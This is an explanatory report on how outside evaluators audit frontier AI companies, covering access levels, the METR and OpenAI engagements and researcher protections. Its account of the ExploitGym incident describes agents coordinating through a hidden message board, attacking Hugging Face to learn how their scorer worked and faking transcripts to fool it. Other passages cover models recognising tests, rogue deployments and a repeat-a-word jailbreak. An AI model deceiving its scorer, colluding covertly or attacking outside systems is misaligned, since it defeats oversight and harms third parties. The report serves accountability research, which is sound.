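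This is a serious problem for real audits, because an auditor usually won't know what kind of deception to look for, and won't have thousands of replies already labelled as honest or dishonest. Two of the three audits used tiny models that took only five numbers as input and learned from invented data. The third used real language models, but only on a benchmark with one main kind of lie. The scores may also understate what better auditing methods could achieve with the same access.

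The study's results show that asking for as much access as possible is a poor rule, at least for questions about average outputs. They don't refute Casper and colleagues, because "more access" in these experiments meant seeing more of the model's calculations. The probes could not be used to fine-tune the model, search for inputs that break it, or read the developer's records, which are among the main reasons Casper and colleagues give for wanting deeper access. Goyal and colleagues hope that auditors and companies can bargain over access, queries and computing power together.

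Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful that one form of access can make up for another. They think word probabilities could partly make up for a short evaluation, but that without white-box access, a backdoor would be very hard to find even with the whole training dataset. The manipulation audit fits their view, since no number of queries made up for seeing only the prediction.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

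Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for testing whether a model has dangerous abilities.

Access Level 1 gives evaluators black-box access and basic information about the model. They also get snapshots from training, a helpful-only version, the reasoning the model writes before answering, and the ability to switch the safety filters on and off. This level might suit a minor update. Level 2 adds word probabilities, the safety filters' responses, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and details of how the company ran its own tests. It might suit a model that is much more capable than the last one. Both levels allow at least 20 working days, which is longer than many evaluators have had.

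Level 3 adds full access to activations and gradients, a detailed breakdown of the training data, complete reports of internal tests, and more time. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues thought companies could clearly provide Level 2 access. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model. They believed the levels matched three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU code, though they accepted that other readings were possible.

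Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions. The levels cover the whole company because, even if a model passes every test, thieves who copy its weights can run it without the safeguards that the auditor checked.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors get | What they could find | What they could miss |
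|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access and some documents | Obvious dangerous abilities and failed safeguards | Anything the company hides |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, decision records, interviews, some training data | Sloppy safety work and cherry-picked results | Secret training runs and skilled fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, all training data, live monitoring | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Sabotaged monitoring and collusion |
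| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including small secret runs | Tricks that nobody has thought of |

The costs are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. When they published in January 2026, they called AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They include AAL-4 because the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement.

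The same evaluation can score very differently on the two scales. An evaluator could have white-box access to one model for a month and know nothing about a more dangerous model at the same company. To guard against this, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to track a company's computing power. If a company owns far more than its declared projects use, the auditor can ask what the rest is used for. They also think auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

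### Protecting both sides' secrets

Companies have good reasons to be careful about how much access they give evaluators. Even word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, such as the width of its layers, and an evaluator who works for several companies could carry ideas from one to another. Evaluators also have good reasons to keep their tests secret. If a company sees the test questions, it can train its next model on them, and a high score will no longer mean much. Tests about hacking or weapons may also contain dangerous information.

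Bucknall and colleagues describe this situation with sets. P_M is the information the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is the information the evaluator requires from the owner. If the two overlap (P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅), there is a privacy problem. The problem is mutual if the owner also requires something the evaluator wants to keep private (P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅). For example, the evaluator might need the model's activations, which the owner considers a trade secret, while the owner might want to see the evaluator's questions before accepting a bad result.

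The simplest technical protection is to keep the model on the company's servers. The evaluator sends instructions through an application programming interface (API), and the servers return the results. Casper and colleagues call the version with the most access "de facto white-box" access, because the evaluator can run any analysis but can't copy the weights. Keeping the model on the company's servers protects the company much better than the evaluator, since the company can record everything the evaluator sends. This is one reason OpenAI's o3 was tested on a semi-private set of puzzles from ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, and not on the fully private set.

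A secure enclave can protect both the company's model and the evaluator's test. It is an isolated part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look inside while it is running. The company puts in the model, the evaluator puts in the test, and only the agreed results come out. OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, has tried it with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on Nvidia chips, though only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues note that everyone involved still has to be online at the same time.

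Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A company could use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular score while keeping the weights secret. These proofs need to become more efficient before companies can use them reliably on very large models.

Evaluators also want to know that the model they tested is the one customers will get. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number, which would reveal nothing about its design. A dishonest company could put the old number on a new model, so Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors build a statistical signature from the tested model's behaviour and compare it with the released product's signature.

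Ordinary precautions may be enough to protect confidential documents. Auditors can read sensitive papers in a guarded room, use laptops that the company monitors, or divide the work so that nobody sees everything. Companies already use similar arrangements when considering a merger. These protections make it easier for a company to share information, but they can't show that it has shared everything relevant.

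### What remains uncertain with full access

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in roughly 9% of transcripts from one of Anthropic's evaluations. It also describes models that OpenAI trained to deceive less. They did, but they also became more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

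The 9% figure counts only cases where the model put its suspicion into words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) discusses research on a model that signals suspicion by adding a particular kind of note to the code it writes. Researchers can use these notes to find cases where the model seems to have recognised a test without mentioning it.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. With white-box access, they can strengthen or weaken the model's awareness of being tested to see how its behaviour changes. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, one study found that this changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. In another study, researchers edited the reasoning of open-weight models to add or remove thoughts about being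 tested, and found small effects at most. So recognition doesn't make every test worthless, but running more tests won't solve the problem. Three million tests without a failure would limit the plausible failure rate in tests, but the model could still fail more often in use.

Tests can also be poor predictors of how a model behaves in real use even when it hasn't recognised that it is being tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it was very difficult to make sure results meant much outside the settings where evaluators had tested a model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that this is harder with a group of agents than with one model, because more things can vary. Mallen still thought evaluations had produced strong evidence on one important question. He said that current AI systems sometimes cheat at tasks, but don't seem to do so in pursuit of a goal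 beyond the task itself.

An auditor with access to every record also needs time to read them. Charnock and colleagues warn that there is little point in giving evaluators a lot of information if they have only a few days to use it. Even a year might not be enough. Anthropic's monitor blocked about 21,000 actions by AI agents in August 2026, and a person spending one minute on each would need about 350 hours, or nearly nine working weeks, to review those alone.

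The monitor allowed nearly a billion other actions, so an auditor looking for dangerous ones that it missed would have to take a sample. If the auditor read 3,000 at random and found nothing wrong, the 95% upper bound on the share that were dangerous would be one in 1,000, so the monitor could still have missed almost a million. The auditor could use another AI model to read the rest, but would then need to find out how often that model made mistakes.

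## What have outside evaluators been allowed to see and to publish?

Evaluators have to negotiate access with the company they want to examine, and the agreement usually also settles how long they can stay and what they can publish. Three engagements in 2026 had quite different terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies let METR assess the risks from AI agents the companies used internally. In July and August, researchers from METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for embedded assessments, in which outside staff work inside the company with access to some of its models, records and employees.

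| | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face inquiry | OpenAI's embedded assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies examined | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who chose the questions | METR, but each had to bear on the risk it was assessing | METR and OpenAI agreed on seven | OpenAI and each assessor agreed on a subject |
| Access | Best internal models and confidential information | Records of the attack and nine researchers, but not the main model | Selected models and records, and for some assessors approved staff |
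| Time | One-month assessment window | Six days | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Payment | None | None, but about $400,000 in free computing credits | None for Transluce, but OpenAI covers its computing |
| What the company could remove | Its non-public information | Any non-public information except the basic terms | Confidential information, and for Transluce all results on internal-only models |
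| Final say over the rest | METR | METR and Redwood | Transluce for its own report |

The evaluators had a good deal of freedom to draw their own conclusions, but much less freedom to show readers the evidence.

### Four companies, one report

Each company in METR's pilot gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The companies also shared confidential information about what the models could do, how they used and monitored them, and how fast the models were improving. METR assessed companies rather than particular models, so it can repeat the assessment without waiting for a release. This makes the assessment better suited than a system card to finding risks from internal deployment.

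METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR made minor changes in response to their comments. This arrangement gave METR more independence than some earlier agreements, which had required it to submit its evaluations for approval.

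Until a company approved the use of its information, it could still leave the pilot without METR announcing it, so readers of the report can't tell whether a fifth company dropped out after an embarrassing private report. The companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without any note.

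METR also says that its need for good relationships with the companies affected the report. It didn't object to most redactions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' safety or capabilities. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor very relevant. Comparisons would have helped a regulator decide which company to inspect first. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator. That is probably true, but four large companies took part without being legally required to, so they presumably saw some benefit.

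METR does criticise companies in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It said the staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, broad questions and framing. METR's own research had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to surveys like this. Readers could compare the criticism with the original because Anthropic had published the report, which they can't do when METR criticises something only it has seen.

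### What happened at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit software flaws. To prove it had succeeded, an agent had to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they all installed software from the same internal repository. On the evening of 8 July, one agent began leaving messages there by creating folders whose names the others could read. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents eventually used this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Another agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of the board's assignments.

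Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts, the records of their actions and reasoning, and disqualify them for getting the flag the wrong way. So they looked for a way to fool the scorer, and on 11 July they began attacking Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they had obtained the flag.

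Some agents also learned to make their transcripts show one command while they ran another. METR found clear examples in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, all of them small tests. These are the faked logs relevant to whether California should have required OpenAI to report the attack. The agents were apparently trying to fool the scorer, which gives OpenAI a better answer to the argument that they were deceiving their developer. But the argument still has some merit because OpenAI ran the scorer.

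The public first heard of the break-in from Hugging Face, and OpenAI admitted its agents' part days later.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. The day before, METR had published a list of questions that such investigations should answer. The parties agreed on seven questions, six of which closely resembled questions on that list. Those six covered which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, and whether they hid their actions or worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the bad behaviour.

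The researchers agreed not to investigate how training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents might have done something worse. They also left out OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix the problem. The period they studied ended on 13 July, although agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that. The report could therefore explain much of the attack, but could not show whether OpenAI had done enough to prevent another.

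The outside researchers also could not run the main model involved, so they had to work from the records. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. With access to the model, the outside researchers might have repeated part of the experiment and seen what changed its behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had already recorded 44 cases of AI agents defying what users wanted, escaping from tests or fabricating results.

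OpenAI originally gave the evaluators two days on site. During the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They asked how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts and noted gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts covering most of the agents that had used the message board. They then discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' plan, was an agent's name. If OpenAI had held them to two days, that mistake might well have reached the public.

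Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, and a million tokens is very roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading. Three people had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models whose ExploitGym runs were under investigation.

METR says the AI agents that did the analysis had significantly worse judgement than human researchers and produced work that was hard to check. Their search for faked commands missed some by the agent that had founded the message board. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that the AI agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The researchers checked some of the work by hand, for example by tracing 100 randomly chosen messages back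 to the agents that wrote them. The basic counts of messages and agents are probably more reliable than the findings about motives, which depended more on interpreting long and confusing transcripts.

The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 in OpenAI's computing credits. OpenAI also raised the limit on their use of its models from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Outsiders might therefore struggle to repeat the work even if OpenAI published every transcript.

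OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the broad scope and terms of the investigation. The private version contained more than 100 direct quotes from the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 of them in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. METR says that any other removal important to the report's conclusions is explicitly noted.

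The researchers also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after receiving OpenAI's comments. They admit that they considered whether companies would invite outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions. They stand by their findings, but outsiders can't tell how a less cautious version would have read. Their concern was reasonable, because if OpenAI had regretted inviting them, the next company in its position might have investigated alone. Researchers with a legal right to investigate would have less reason to worry about this.

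### The promises of September

On 12 September, two and a half weeks after METR published its findings, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down and promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic pledged to give them the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same for OpenAI. Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control" by the company. OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence", Reuters reported in October.

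Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies still wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. They feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Having employees watch might protect secrets, but it could also discourage staff from speaking frankly. The ban would make it harder for the same people to compare several companies, as METR's pilot could have done.

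Companies have reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached any sensitive information. An evaluator that holds secrets from several leading AI companies will attract people who want to steal them.

By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. It told Reuters that outside reviewers it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it kept the right to approve reports while they learned how its models worked and built a relationship with the company. It also said that Reuters' account did not describe "all" of its discussions, which leaves open whether it described some. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not want the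 right to approve whole reports.

A company that must approve an evaluator's report before publication can block it because it dislikes the conclusions. If the company can only redact confidential facts, the evaluator can still publish its conclusions, but readers may be unable to judge them. For example, an evaluator might conclude that a company's training method rewards models for deceiving people. The evidence would include a description of the method, which may be one of the company's most valuable secrets. If the company redacted that description, the public would see an alarming conclusion but not what supported it.

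Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. When it announced the choice, it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new evaluator, it can approve Faculty's reports, which would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. The White House Accord also required independent evaluation but didn't specify how companies should conduct it. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter from evaluators that listed broad access, control of their own findings and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions.

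### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each agreement covers a different subject, and the terms vary a good deal.

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to work secretly against OpenAI, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo plans to publish two reports.

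METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns by earning rewards for doing tasks well. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and will see OpenAI's monitoring records and versions of the model from different stages of training. In October, METR proposed that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and computing systems as an employee studying similar questions. In a footnote quoted by Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged that the assessment would be "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

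Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models for six weeks from early December, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

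Goodfire will study the inner workings of models to help OpenAI monitor training and correct bad behaviour. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an independent assessment. He also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't rely on it as an independent check on the company.

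Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two large exceptions. OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that only OpenAI uses, which the public already knows least about. If it found that an unreleased model deceived its testers but the released ones did not, its public report could cover only the released ones. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version, so at least some people other than the company's managers will see it.

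Under Apollo's slightly different rules, OpenAI can remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. This is a useful safeguard if both sides agree on what counts as confidential, but much of what an evaluator sees inside a company will be confidential in some sense.

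### Who the evaluators can talk to

OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. It also approves which employees Apollo can speak to. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it.

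Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it in these discussions unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in an "attestation". Suppose an engineer on the approved list says that her team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for other evidence, such as a gap in the test records. If it finds none, it can report only that OpenAI declined to provide an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

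This rule has a sensible purpose, since the engineer could be mistaken or repeating gossip, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm evidence against itself. An employee who isn't on the list faces a greater problem, because OpenAI will know about the conversation before it properly begins, and the people with the most serious complaints may be the least willing to accept that.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Those messages would show how staff discussed a worrying result before they knew an outsider would ask about it. Anthropic considered its own Slack messages useful enough to include among the records behind its R&D Automation Index.

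Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give the company the final say over much of what the investigators examine. It also objects that OpenAI has given each assessor different terms. Some of those differences are reasonable, since a team reviewing tests doesn't need the same records as one examining a training run. But the different terms will make the reports harder to compare, and readers won't always know whether an assessor left something out because it was irrelevant or because OpenAI withheld it.

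OpenAI replied that there were no established standards for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, these can include source code, training data and monitoring systems, which is more access than most evaluators have ever had.

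Transluce's access still isn't what Altman promised. Transluce says it is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz agrees, but is also glad that OpenAI chose credible evaluators without being forced to. He notes that the company presented the programme as part of its White House Accord commitments and didn't mention Altman's much stronger pledge. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but haven't settled the details.

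### What METR could tell the public about Anthropic

By late November, METR had published a major study, begun before the September pledges, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and had access to data on training and computing power, results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

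METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Very roughly, 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in the research. The system card for Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's public models, had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR also had access to newer, unreleased models, and including them raised the figure to 1.9. Outsiders who saw only the public models would have underestimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

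The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls and interviews, employees using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence because people had answered quickly and because one person working faster doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company by the same amount.

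Anthropic used its right to redact. "We redacted a lot," its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions as a way to protect commercial secrets and keep other developers from moving faster.

But the redactions affected an important part of the report. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this, and its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles, so readers can't see why METR's understanding changed. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust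 its judgement more than is ideal. Anthropic could make that judgement easier to trust by letting a second evaluator read the full report and publish an opinion on whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

Even a redacted report can give outsiders grounds to challenge a company. Based on her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's safety policy, Cotra wrote that the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research. In April, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview to be below that threshold, based mainly on its own staff's experience. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood relative to the policy.

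McCandlish also said that METR's study was separate from the embedded evaluators Amodei had promised, so it isn't a test of how well that programme works. Transluce's embedded team won't start its six weeks until December, so it can't finish before January 2027.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR does not accept payment for assessing risks at AI companies, although its *Featured Research* says that it accepts access to models and free use of them. It can work without fees because others fund it. In August 2026, it said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot either. An evaluator that depends on a company's fees might worry that publishing a harsh report would lose it the next contract, a problem these two have largely avoided.

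Outside evaluators must depend on AI companies for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". If OpenAI stopped working with METR, METR would keep its $71 million but lose its view of OpenAI's internal models, and it would struggle to buy a substitute.

Under Illinois's law, the company pays its auditor, and the auditor has a legal right to the access it needs. That right could make the auditor more independent, in some respects, than an unpaid evaluator who can see only what the company agrees to show. But the company will still choose its auditor, and may look for one that asks easy questions.

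### Government testers

Government institutes don't need fees or donations. But the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, work with companies under voluntary agreements, so they too have to stay on reasonably good terms with those companies.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer and visit websites for its user. CAISI found two new security flaws. Its experts at first thought attackers couldn't use them, but then combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, it could have let someone control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI says it also worked with UK AISI to test its safeguards against biological misuse.

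Working privately with the testers gave OpenAI a chance to fix the problems before attackers heard about them. But it also let the company present the problems as part of a success story about cooperation. OpenAI's account describes what the testers found only in the cases the company picked as examples.

The institutes have also published results themselves, with varying amounts of detail. In May 2024, the British institute released test results for five models but identified them only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Later that year, it and its American counterpart published joint reports on OpenAI's o1 and the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both of which they had tested before release. A customer deciding whether to use o1 could look up what government testers had found, but the earlier results were of little use to anyone who didn't know which models the colours referred to.

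## What can outsiders learn without the company's permission?

METR, Transluce and the government institutes examined models on terms the developers had accepted. Outsiders can also get information without the developer's agreement. Researchers can test any product they can buy, and European law lets some of them demand data from large online platforms. Employees can disclose what they know, and a company can announce that someone else's AI agent has broken into its systems.

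### Testing what anyone can buy

Anyone with an account has black-box access to a public model, which is sometimes enough to discover things the developer keeps private. In 2023, a team that included Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. The model eventually began printing text memorised from its training data instead, including a real person's contact details. The team recovered more than 10,000 memorised examples for about $200. OpenAI didn't publish its training data, so this was rare direct evidence of what the data contained. The team told OpenAI about the flaw and waited about three months before publishing. Soon afterwards, ChatGPT began warning people who tried the prompt that they might be breaking its terms of service.

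Those terms are a problem for researchers. AI companies generally forbid customers from getting around a model's safeguards or using it to produce dangerous material. A researcher testing whether a chatbot will explain how to build a bomb has to send much the same request as someone who wants to build one, and the company may close both accounts. Midjourney banned Reid Southen, a film illustrator, after he showed that its image generator could produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Researchers may also worry about being sued, because American laws against hacking and bypassing copy protection don't clearly exempt this kind of work.

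*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that AI companies make two voluntary commitments to outside researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and in the public interest, as long as they follow the established rules for reporting security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to close their accounts. More than 100 researchers signed an open letter in March 2024 asking AI companies to make both promises.

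The proposal's most important condition is that the company must not be the sole judge of who acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic both had that power at the time. A company with that power could respond to a finding it disliked by deciding that the researcher had acted in bad faith. The technical promise is harder to keep than the legal one because criminals can also claim to be researchers. A university or another independent body could vet applicants so that companies would not choose their own critics.

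*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues published in 2025, focuses on what happens after someone finds a flaw. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on its competitors' models too, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed. The paper proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw and protect the people who send them, and a shared centre that would pass each report to everyone affected. Software companies have used similar arrangements for security bugs for years.

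Companies have since adopted parts of these proposals. In August 2024, Anthropic began offering invited researchers up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on many subjects. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that defeated its protections against biological misuse, but participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement. These programmes help the companies fix problems, but the public may never hear what participants found.

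The EU's code of practice comes closer to a legal safe harbour. Companies that sign it promise to give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release. They also promise not to take legal action over the testing or the published findings if the evaluators follow certain rules. Each company still chooses the evaluators, using criteria it publishes, and someone who finds a flaw while using an ordinary account isn't assured of the same protection.

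### A legal right to data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. It applies to online platforms and search engines, such as Facebook, TikTok and X, that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and how many likes they got. They don't need to work at a university, so someone at a campaign group can apply. But they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them, be able to protect the data, and study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health.

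To get data that the public can't see, a researcher must belong to a research organisation and apply to a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base, often Ireland, decides whether to approve the project. If it does, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that handing them over would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, including trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest an alternative, and the coordinator decides whether to accept it. The researchers must make their results public free of charge.

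OpenAI decides which requests for more access to grant under its agreement with Transluce. Under Article 40, a company can raise the same concerns about secrets, but a public official makes the final decision.

Researchers could not use their right to non-public data until 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Their right to public data is older, but platforms have often provided that data reluctantly. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had put researchers through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data.

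In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, partly because X had obstructed researchers' access to public data. X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, and the Commission treated this as part of the violation. A company can therefore be penalized for using its terms to keep these researchers out, but someone testing a chatbot generally has no comparable right if the company's terms forbid the testing.

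Article 40 doesn't give researchers access to an unreleased frontier model, because it covers designated services and the risks they create for people in the EU. A model that only the developer's staff use isn't an online platform and has no public users to study. Article 40 can still cover some uses of AI. The Commission's rules include tests of new platform features before release among the data researchers may request, and a researcher might be able to ask how X's chatbot, Grok, affects what people see on X. But that wouldn't entitle anyone to the training records of the next Grok. A similar right for frontier AI would have to cover developers as well as services, and internal as well as public use.

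### What employees may report

Employees can reveal things that no outside test would show, such as whether managers ignored a warning. They may also suffer serious consequences for doing so. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 when he refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage.

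In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and the risks that worried the signatories weren't yet illegal. The signatories asked companies to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against employees who went public after other routes had failed.

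California's SB 53 now protects some reports of dangers that break no law. A frontier developer can't prevent or punish a report by a covered employee who reasonably believes that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If a fired employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

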